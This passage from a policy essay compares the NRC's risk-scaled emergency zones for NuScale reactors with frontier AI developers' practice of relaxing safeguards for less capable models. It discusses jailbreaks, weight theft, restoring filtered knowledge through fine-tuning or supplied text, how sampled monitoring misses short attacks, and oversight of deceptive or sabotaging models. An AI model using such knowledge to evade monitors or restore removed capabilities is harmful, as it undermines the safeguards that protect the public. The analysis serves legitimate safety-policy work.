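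The staff pressed NuScale to justify the threshold and developed their own approach. They concluded that the proposal did not cover a range of accidents consistent with the 1978 report, which relied on a study that considered earthquakes and included severe accidents with large releases. NuScale issued Revision 3 in June 2022 with a new threshold. It kept a separate test for earthquakes because estimates of their frequency and force are very uncertain, and because the usual statistics push the averages towards the pessimistic end. The statistical point is fair, but wide uncertainty is also a reason to keep rare earthquakes in the analysis.

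The new threshold is proprietary, so the public version of the report leaves it blank. NuScale also withheld the details of how an applicant shows that it meets the 200 rem limit. If ordinary severe accidents are excluded as too rare, the withheld information covers most of what could extend the zone beyond the site boundary, and county officials and neighbours cannot check it.

The staff accepted Revision 3 with eight conditions of use. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the ones on earthquakes:

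- The ground motion expected at the site must stay within the motion that the certified design can withstand.
- The threshold is tied to a particular strength for the plant as a whole. Engineers express this as the shaking at which they are 95 percent confident that the chance of failure is below 5 percent.
- The utility must demonstrate both when it applies and again for the finished plant, before loading fuel.

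Checking the finished plant is the most useful of these conditions because it requires the utility to compare the calculation with what its contractors built. Nearly everything else in the method is based on the plant's design.

### A defence-in-depth review that cannot widen the zone

After the calculation, the applicant reviews the plant's defence in depth, first against five levels of protection set out by an international advisory group, then against seven factors from NRC guidance, such as a reasonable balance between the layers. The fifth level is reducing the harm from a large release, which is the purpose of emergency planning. The applicant therefore has to confirm that this level is in place while using a method that may remove most of the off-site preparation for it.

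The review is qualitative and separate from the choice of accidents. The final radius is the largest of four distances, one for each of the three dose limits and one for the site boundary, and none of them comes from the review. A weak result could lead an applicant to add equipment or a reviewer to ask hard questions, but the method does not require a wider zone in response. A fixed minimum distance for the first few plants would have been a simple way to connect the review to the size of the zone.

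### What the approval settled

In October 2022, the day after the advisory committee's letter, NuScale announced that a zone ending at the site boundary was achievable at "a wide range of potential plant sites" (NuScale, 2022). World Nuclear News reported the letter as the regulator's acceptance, but the committee only advises. The approval came from the staff, and the NRC's *NuScale EPZ LTR, TR-0915-17772, Revision 3, -A Version Verification* (2022) dates the release of the accepted version to 22 November.

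None of this set a zone for any plant, because the size is determined only when a utility applies to build at a particular site. The utility still has to do most of the work. It needs a PRA that covers every hazard and operating mode at the site, local weather data, an earthquake analysis, and source terms for the module it will install. The advisory committee plans to review the first application itself. NuScale expects its zones to end within a mile of the reactor, where the committee warned that the timing of a release and the way air swirls around buildings may matter more than distance.

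### A module of exactly 250 megawatts

The old case-by-case exception for small reactors offered another route, but documents differ on its power limit. The NRC's 2023 rule gives the limit as "less than 250 MWt", while NuScale's *Response to Request for Additional Information* and the advisory committee's letter give it as "250 MWt or less".

The wording excludes the US460 because NuScale rates each module at exactly 250 megawatts thermal. The 60 MWe module once planned for Idaho, rated at about 200 megawatts thermal, would have been in the class.

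The practical consequences are small, because a utility can use the 2023 rule or ask for an exemption. NuScale's method has no power limit either. Its conditions cover "variations and derivatives" of the original design with up to twelve modules in a pool, which seems to include US460. There could still be an argument over the condition that the plant perform its safety functions for 72 hours without alternating or direct current. The direct-current system in US460 has some role in safety, but the staff didn't classify it as safety-related, so the design probably passes.

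### The case against smaller zones

The NRC heard objections to scaled zones over several years. In 2017 its draft case for a new rule drew 57 submissions from individuals, environmental and industry groups, states, a tribal government and FEMA. Commissioner Jeff Baran voted against the proposed rule in 2019. The 2020 proposal drew 2,212 submissions, of which 2,087 were form letters or close copies, and the NRC counted 649 distinct comments.

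**The risk assessment is uncertain.** Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has long argued that reactors without operating experience can't justify weaker safeguards. NuScale concedes part of his premise in a footnote to its report. It says its probabilistic risk assessment can't meet every requirement of the industry standard because a new design has no operating experience and nobody can walk through a plant that hasn't been built.

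The NRC answered that its staff already check the accident analysis in the safety review. This is sensible, but it makes the emergency plan only as good as that review, which nearly missed boron dilution for US600. The advisory committee expected the problem to be worse for reactors that do not use ordinary water, where "engineering judgement may have to replace mechanistic analytic calculations".

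Lyman's objection is strongest against arguments from very low frequencies and much weaker against arguments from the size of the core and the heat capacity of the pool, which engineers can measure. The objection would be hard to apply to a zone that stayed small even if the containment failed. NuScale's method does not require that, because it allows up to 200 rem outside the zone in such an accident.

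**Planning is a separate layer.** On this view, authorities prepare to evacuate people because the designers may be wrong, so the decision to prepare should not depend on the designers' calculations. The Commission had already answered this argument in the Clinch River case, described below, saying that a site-boundary zone did not remove a layer of defence in depth because emergency planning would be "appropriately scaled to reflect the potential hazards posed by the facility". In the 2023 rule it added that the ability to protect people does not depend on having a zone, which is only a planning tool.

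The NRC has good precedents for scaling emergency planning zones. Guidance for research reactors of up to 50 megawatts allows zones that range from the reactor building to 800 metres beyond it. The agency also approved smaller zones for permanently closed reactors, such as Kewaunee in Wisconsin. But in those cases outsiders could check that the hazard was small, because the reactor had little power or had shut down. They cannot make the same check when the hazard is small only because an accident is supposedly rare.

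The 10-mile zone also gave authorities a trained organisation and a working plan that they could extend if an accident turned out worse than expected. A 2013 industry paper, on which NuScale based its method, stressed that a small plant's plan should allow for the same kind of expansion. NuScale answered that the site's emergency plan would provide the base for expansion. But if the zone ends at the fence, that plan has no evacuation routes or practised county staff to extend, so the objectors have the stronger argument on this point.

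**Responders lose practice.** The NRC excused state and local organisations from radiological drills at plants with a site-boundary zone because they would only need to provide firefighting, policing and medical care on the site. It also cited better technology, such as FEMA's public alert system.

Alerts can warn people, but they do not prepare a sheriff's office to run a checkpoint where cars may be contaminated. The NRC is right that practice costs money and that most small plants would never need it. Evacuation is also dangerous. Many people died in the rush out of the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, so preparing to move people who don't need to move is not necessarily safer. A compromise would have been to hold one joint exercise before the plant starts and another every few years, which would cost far less than the full programme and keep some of the skill.

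### Clinch River

TVA sought a scaled zone before the rule existed, when it applied to the NRC for an early site permit at Clinch River. Such a permit settles questions about a site before the utility chooses a reactor. TVA (2019) explained in slides that it used design values from several vendors. It submitted two emergency plans, one for a zone ending at the site boundary and one for a 2-mile zone, and a method for choosing between them.

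The Commission granted the permit in December 2019, after its staff found that the basis for a smaller zone gave the public the same protection as the zone around a large plant. Like NuScale's approval three years later, the decision accepted a method for sizing the zone and left the final size to a later application for a specific reactor.

TVA then chose GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300, and NRC (2026) announced the construction permit after a 14-month review. The reactor produces about 870 megawatts of heat, more than three times as much as a US460 module. This output is far too high for the old case-by-case class but within the 2023 rule's limit.

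The construction permit does not have to settle the size of the zone, because at that stage an applicant describes only its preliminary plans for coping with an emergency. The NRC fully reviews emergency planning at the operating licence stage, so that review could be the first real test of a scaled zone at a commercial small reactor. The design will have more operating history than NuScale's, since boiling water reactors have run for decades.

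### Changes since the rule

Other developers have followed NuScale in asking the NRC to approve a zone method before they apply for an operating licence. TerraPower, which is developing a sodium-cooled reactor, first submitted its method in March 2023 and was on its third revision by October 2024 (*Plume Exposure Pathway Emergency Planning Zone Methodology Topical Report*, 2024). The advisory committee's warning about judgement replacing calculation applies more to TerraPower's reactor than to NuScale's.

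In July 2025, NuScale (2025) also asked the staff to approve a report on the emergency response organisation for its plants. That team has more to do when the zone ends at the site fence, because it has to assess any release and advise outside authorities who have no radiological plan of their own.

The largest change, still a proposal, is in the July 2026 licensing package, which would open performance-based emergency planning to every type of reactor, including the large water-cooled plants that the NRC left out in 2023. The agency said then that those plants already had a working framework and that their owners had shown no clear interest in changing it. In 2014 its staff advised against moving operating plants to a new system because the move would take resources and could cause uncertainty.

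A large core would not necessarily get a small zone. A 3,000-megawatt reactor holds about twelve times as much short-lived radioactive material as a US460 module. At the rate dose falls with distance in the invented example, a release twelve times larger moves the 1 rem line about five times farther out, so a 1-mile zone becomes a 5-mile one. The 5-mile zone would still have half the radius and a quarter of the area of the present zone.

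Lyman's argument would be somewhat weaker for large plants, because their decades of operating records make their risk assessments more reliable than NuScale's. The argument about practice would be stronger, because the counties around those plants already have sirens, evacuation studies and people who have rehearsed, and a smaller zone would let these preparations lapse.

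## What AI developers already relax when a model lacks a capability

The largest AI developers already scale their safeguards to the danger a model poses, much as the NRC's 2023 rule scales an emergency planning zone to the dose from an accident. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, and add protections if it can. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, lists capability thresholds, security for the model's weights and limits on deployment among the policies' shared features. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's consent.

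The policies are voluntary, and each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. NuScale had to persuade a regulator.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) have the best-known policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table shows the three companies' main thresholds.

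| Threshold | Limits on use | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users; bug bounties and attack tests | Added security controls |
| Anthropic: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | The same protections, covering more kinds of request | At least as strong as for known weapons |
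| Google DeepMind: the model adds severe risk through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Measures such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification | Level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind: the model substantially speeds up AI research | Similar measures, which also cover risky uses inside the company | Level 3, or level 4 if it can replace a research team |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2 should stop professional but opportunistic thieves, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 the routine operations of capable states. Google DeepMind's "2+" adds measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

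A classifier here is a separate model that reads the user's request and the answer, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic described the full set of safeguards it was still building: access controls, then real-time classifiers, then slower and more thorough monitoring, and finally a quick response to any new jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The layers designed to prevent weapons misuse would not apply to users of a model below the threshold.

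Google DeepMind is the most explicit about how it treats models below its capability levels. A model that reaches none of them "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and deployment, because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. The framework then does not require the company to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, or to meet the recommended security level. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it still applies certain safety and security measures to all its models as part of normal development. In April 2026 it also added lower "tracked" levels with lighter duties in some domains, so the framework's safeguards there no longer drop straight from full to none.

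Anthropic's policy doesn't call for weapons classifiers on models below its first threshold, but the company still has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever they can do. Anthropic also accepts inability as an argument, but only about sabotage. Where a model has wide access to sensitive systems and might sabotage them, Anthropic recommends that developers make a case that it won't. While the risk is only plausible, the case "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". Once the risk is harder to rule out, the developer will likely need some mix of restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour.

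OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it remained the foundation of its approach. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the direction of the misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. That complaint is fair and also applies to the other two companies. An NRC reviewer can compare a projected dose with 1 rem, but none of these documents sets a number for how often a filter may fail.

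All three companies also allow relief based on what other developers have released, even when a model has dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a dangerous model if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection. Anthropic can use the same kind of comparison, but its board and its independent trust must approve the Risk Report if the comparison plays a major role. This reasoning holds for one company at a time, but if every developer compares itself to the least careful one, safeguards weaken everywhere while the danger stays the same.

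### Deciding that a model is below the line

Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that a model should trip them before it becomes dangerous. Its testers aim to give the model suitable tools and computing time, because outsiders may try much harder than the developer to draw out a dangerous ability. A later version gets a full new assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case. This rule has the same weakness as the NRC's review of US460, because both depend on somebody noticing that a change matters.

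Ruling out a capability has become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, giving up some of the relief its finding allowed.

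Outsiders have also disagreed with a developer's finding. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to non-public data when it examined Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

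Five days later, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One way to meet the threshold is for AI to help double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective, because the developer fits two years' progress into one. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model at the time, is dated a day before the declaration. In it Anthropic says, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold.

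A developer can therefore withdraw relief when it forecasts a capability, before any test finds it. That is prudent where models improve faster than anyone can build safeguards. Anthropic went further on 30 November by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

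### Two recent Claude releases

A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks less, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations.

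Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. The first finding requires biological safeguards, and the second keeps the model out of the stricter tier. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards as on the previous model, Fable 5. In cybersecurity, where the new model was stronger, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. It still let everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

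Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model that Anthropic released in October 2026, shows the relief more clearly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) gives the results of a test of multi-stage cyber operations, which Anthropic ran with the safeguards switched off:

| Model | Challenges completed |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (pre-release version) | 3.3% |
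| Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.6% |

Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 somewhat lighter cyber safeguards than its other recent models. Users can do more kinds of defensive work with it than with Sonnet 5.5, but it still blocks penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* reported that the biology safeguards, by contrast, are similar to those on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.

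Haiku 5.5 also has tighter cyber safeguards than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. According to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*, it is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for a narrow set of high-risk cyber requests. Earlier small models were not capable enough to need them.

A low score is weaker evidence for a cheap model than for an expensive one. In another test, on known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Haiku 5.5 managed to run code of its own choosing in 4 of 410 attempts, or about 1 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

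$$1 - (1 - 0.0098)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Real attempts are not independent, and the successes may all have come from one or two easy flaws. But Haiku 5.5 costs about 75 percent less to run than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), so repeated attempts are cheap. A developer that relaxes a filter because of a low success rate should work out how many attempts an attacker could afford.

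### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

European regulators have put in writing a form of relief for models that are no more dangerous than one already accepted. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

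Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk is already acceptable. They are also excused from giving outside evaluators access for research on that risk after release. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer has to know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

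- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could raise the risk.

The relief covers only one layer of checking, since the developer must still assess the risk and keep it acceptable. It is much narrower than Google DeepMind's rule, which exempts a model below every capability level from all the framework's safeguards. The third condition is the most useful because it concerns the model's design. A developer that filtered texts on pathogens out of the training data could cite the filter when arguing that the new model is no riskier than the old one, though it would still need the benchmark scores.

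The Code separately exempts signatories from securing the weights of any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the condition gets easier to meet each time somebody releases a stronger downloadable model.

### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every downstream safeguard. Users run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot check accounts, filter requests or see what people ask. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. The model keeps its safety training, but a user can remove it by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on chosen examples).

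The developer also can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied its file. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company serves from its own computers, because the company can withdraw a model once people clearly misuse it. NuScale's containment, which doesn't get a whole-vessel leak test, is similarly hard to change later, but the NRC could order the plant to shut down.

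Google DeepMind's framework allows open release even of a model above a critical level, if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A model below every critical level needs no such judgement. An open model that lacks a dangerous ability therefore gets the most relief of any, but it must still lack the ability after outsiders have tried to restore it.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

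OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It had removed hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, from their training data with filters it had already used for the earlier GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of attackers before the release.

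For biology, OpenAI gathered tasks related to creating a threat and trained gpt-oss on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model to solve hacking puzzles in a coding environment. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have raised biological capability slightly, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI counted these findings among its reasons for releasing the weights.

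This is a better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, because it gives the testers the same tools a real attacker would have. OpenAI also has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But the comparison with other models cannot show how much the filter contributed or how much general ability the model lost because of it. Measuring either would require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The comparison also doesn't separate what the model learned in fine-tuning from what it looked up, since browsing was part of the attack. The result could become outdated, because better fine-tuning methods and search tools could get more out of the same weights.

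### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, is strong mainly because it compares matched models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. Models of this size were far from the frontier even then, but they were big enough to learn that material.

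The researchers filtered hundreds of billions of words in automated stages. They first used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, which took little computation, and then a classifier decided which of those to drop. Filtering took a small fraction of the computing needed for training. They measured its effect with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, setting aside those a model could answer by spotting a pattern in the options.

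The filtered models did little better than guessing on this knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The more important result came when they tried to teach the models what was missing. Earlier methods suppress knowledge after training, and a few dozen steps of fine-tuning can usually undo them. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the earlier methods could take. (A token is a word or part of one.)

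That is a lot of fine-tuning, but less than a thousandth of the roughly half a trillion tokens the models were trained on. A well-funded group could pay for the computing. Collecting and sorting the text would take more work, and a group that already had it would need the model less.

Filtering failed against the simpler approach of putting the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would. The filtered models had lost the facts but could still read and reason about them when they were supplied. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but it failed when an attacker fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the text.

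This limits the relief to particular uses. A filtered model lacks some dangerous knowledge when it works offline, but with a search engine it may be nearly as useful to an attacker as an unfiltered model, at least for facts that are online. Weapons work is hard partly because much of the knowledge it requires is not online, but a model trained on public text would not have learned that knowledge even without filtering.

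### How well newer methods remove knowledge

The size of the reported effect depends a good deal on how researchers express it. Chen, Tucker, Panickssery and colleagues at Anthropic, in the 2025 post *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that their filter cut performance on harmful weapons questions by 33 percent. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent on questions with four options, so the calculation is

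$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The filter cut the model's above-chance knowledge score by a third, and that score was already low. It had no significant effect on the useful abilities tested, such as mathematics and coding. This would be a weak safety case because two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

Filters also make mistakes, and a large model can learn from the few documents that slip through. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025), Shilov, Cloud, Gema and colleagues instead kept the suspect text in the training data but let it change only a reserved part of the model, which they then deleted. In a test that targeted Wikipedia's biology articles, with some documents mislabeled, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as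 it did for a model trained to forget it afterward. The model was tiny, so it is not yet known whether the method works at commercial scale.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford used a finer filter that removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A document about cooking that mentions a drug would lose only the medical words. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less harm than removing documents to the abilities they wanted to keep.

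They also trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and found that the filter worked better on the bigger ones. For the largest, they reported a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine, meaning the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. This is encouraging for developers, since a bigger model might have learned more from whatever the filter missed. But their largest model was very small by commercial standards.

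Both papers deal mainly with whether further training brings the knowledge back. Neither solves the problem *Deep Ignorance* found with text in the prompt, because a model that reads well can still learn from what a user gives it. The loss of useful ability may also be larger in practice than the tests suggest. People pay for help with medicine and biology, and a developer that filtered out those subjects thoroughly would have a worse product for doctors and researchers. Removing only the most dangerous parts of virology would preserve more useful ability, but it needs a much more precise filter.

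### Designed or only tested?

No developer or regulator seems to have relaxed a safeguard because a model was designed to lack a capability. The gpt-oss release comes closest, since OpenAI filtered the training data and then gave up nearly all control over how the models were used. But OpenAI's published argument rested on the worst-case tests, and it would have applied equally to an unfiltered model with the same results.

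Haiku 5.5 had low test scores when it received its relief. Under Google DeepMind's framework, it matters whether a model reaches a capability level, but not why it falls short. Design plays a small part when the company decides whether a new version needs a full assessment, because its staff look at the model's origin and size along with its benchmark results. In Europe, developers must consider known differences in design, but mainly as a reason to refuse relief.

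A utility that replaces the equipment on which an NRC exemption was based has to justify the exemption again. A developer that filtered a model's training data and later trained the model on medical or biological text would have made a similar change. But Google DeepMind's rules would require a new assessment only if the company's own checks showed a meaningful gain in ability, and they would not require one if someone else did the training on published weights.

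## How much relief designed inability could justify

NuScale's exemptions suggest that a developer that has built an AI model without a dangerous capability could ask whether the inability fully serves the purpose of a given safeguard. The smaller emergency zones suggest also asking how much harm remains if the inability fails.

Writers on AI policy already borrow a good deal from the nuclear industry, but mostly ideas other than regulatory relief for safer designs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Those on domestic regulation discuss NRC-style oversight, liability, incident reporting, and a company's duty to show that its risks stay below a preset limit. For example, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses the nuclear precedent to argue for limited but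 strict liability and compulsory insurance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes licences for the riskiest AI work, as in other dangerous industries.

The lessons Hatz describes don't cover exemptions, passive design or emergency zones, so applying NuScale's relief to AI models is an inference, and one with a known weakness. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats nuclear defence in depth as a useful starting point but warns that many specific measures transfer badly. AI systems are software, they can fail in more ways than reactors, and it is hard to estimate how often their safety mechanisms fail.

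### What counts as an inability

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set a demanding standard for a claim of inability. The model must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The developer has to establish six things:

1. Testers have worked out how people, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
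2. The testers have designed substitute tasks, such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after the testers fine-tune it to succeed.
4. Fine-tuning is a reliable way to bring out the ability.
5. The model will still fail as it learns or as people modify it during its period of use.
6. The testers are good enough at finding dangerous strategies, compared with the people who would misuse the model.

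Clymer and colleagues think the last item could be hard to justify, because testers will not find the best way to combine a model with other software. The fifth is also hard to justify for a model that stays on the market for a year while its developer adds tools to it.

A weaker claim, which they call a control argument, is that the model is safe because something around it prevents the harm. Many claims about filtered models are really control arguments. If a model lacks knowledge of pathogens but could use documents that a user pasted in, its safety depends on somebody checking the documents, so the developer can't cite the inability as a reason to stop checking them.

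NuScale had two separate arguments for relief, which are easy to confuse. Passive cooling makes an accident less likely, and a small core limits what an accident can release. Filtering the training data resembles passive cooling because it makes a model less likely to give dangerous help. But if somebody restores the missing knowledge, the model can use it with all its general ability. A weak model is more like the small core, because it can do little with dangerous knowledge even when that knowledge is available.

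A powerful model with filtered training data is therefore closer to a large reactor with passive cooling. There is a good case for exempting it from some safeguards but a poor case for scaling down its requirements. The reverse may be true of a small, cheap model that has no filtering but could do little harm.

Whether there is time to act also matters under the 2023 rule, and developers should consider it too. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user as soon as it notices a problem. If causing harm would take the user months of further work, that may be soon enough. An automated cyberattack leaves much less time. A company that has published the model's weights can't cut anyone off.

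### Safeguard by safeguard

The table applies both questions to a capable model that a company runs on its own computers. The company has removed one dangerous subject, such as work on pathogens, from the training data.

| Safeguard | Possible relief | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters for the removed subject | Reduce: stop blocking ordinary questions, but keep checking technical text that users or search tools supply | The model has little to reveal from memory but can work with what it reads |
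| Misuse filters for other subjects | Keep | Ignorance of pathogens does not prevent help with hacking or fraud |
| Account vetting | Drop any vetting whose only purpose is access to the removed subject; keep the rest | Vetting cannot unlock knowledge that the model lacks, but it also keeps out known criminals |
| Weight security | Keep, unless the ability stays missing after determined retraining | A thief can retrain the model and escapes every other safeguard |
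| Usage monitoring | Reduce for the removed subject: review a sample instead of everything | The developer needs some way to discover that the inability has failed |
| Incident response | Keep, with fewer drills on the removed subject | Somebody has to act if the inability fails, and a plan costs little |
| Oversight of the model's own conduct | Keep | Missing facts do not make a model honest or obedient |

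Reducing the misuse filter is the closest match to a NuScale exemption, which typically waived part of a rule and kept the rest. Blocking a simple question adds no protection if the model can't answer it. The filter would still be needed for supplied text, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data for *Deep Ignorance* could still use such text. A developer could remove more of the filter if it also removed web search and file uploads, but many customers would not want the resulting product.

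A model's lack of dangerous knowledge is a weak reason to relax its weight security, because a thief gets the model without its classifiers or monitoring and can train it on anything. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that someone could steal or leak a model before its release, when user-facing safeguards aren't yet in place.

Sampling works well enough for monitoring when an attack takes a long time. Suppose that staff review one exchange in 100 and that an attacker needs 200 exchanges to get anywhere. The chance that they review at least one is

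$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Both numbers are invented, and a reviewer might not recognise the exchange as dangerous. If somebody needs only five exchanges, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The developer should therefore keep automatic alarms for unusual behaviour and save money on routine human review. Monitoring is also meant to find routes that nobody thought of, as the whole-vessel leak test was at older reactors.

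The duties that remain at a plant without an off-site emergency planning zone are a reasonable guide to incident response for AI companies. A company with a filtered model would likewise need a way to receive reports, withdraw the model and warn others.

Oversight of the model's own conduct covers checks on whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or evades instructions. Filtering facts out of the training data does very little here. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with two projects that had filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. The filtered models in those projects sometimes resisted harmful prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because their own filtering targeted knowledge, while the other projects targeted tendencies. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, which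 a developer can remove, but a tendency to be rude or to comply with a bad request can emerge without any particular document.

A developer might still relax this oversight by showing that the model is too weak to sabotage anything. That claim would need its own tests, and the model's lack of knowledge about pathogens would not support it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 200 people seriously try to get dangerous help from the model that lacks the removed subject. One attempt in 1,000 restores enough of the ability to matter, and the remaining safeguards then fail to stop the person one time in 20. The company will tolerate one case of dangerous help per century. Each case counts as harm here, although most would probably not lead to an attack.

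Let N be the number of attempts a year, r the chance that an attempt restores the ability and s the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. The expected number of cases a year is

$$H = N\,r\,s = 200 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

This is exactly once a century, so the company just meets its limit. If T is the tolerable number of cases a year, the highest failure rate it can accept in the remaining safeguards is

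$$s_{max} = \frac{T}{N\,r}$$

| Chance that an attempt restores the ability | Restorations a year | Highest acceptable failure rate of the remaining safeguards | Cases of dangerous help if they fail 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (no designed inability) | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 10 a year |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10 years |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 a year |

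Because of designed inability, the company's remaining safeguards can fail 1,000 times as often as those on an unfiltered model. But this relief shrinks in proportion if the company has underestimated r. If restoration is ten times likelier than the company thought, its safeguards are ten times too weak. If it is 100 times likelier, somebody gets dangerous help every year. Even then the filter is useful, because the model's safeguards can fail ten times as often as an unfiltered model's.

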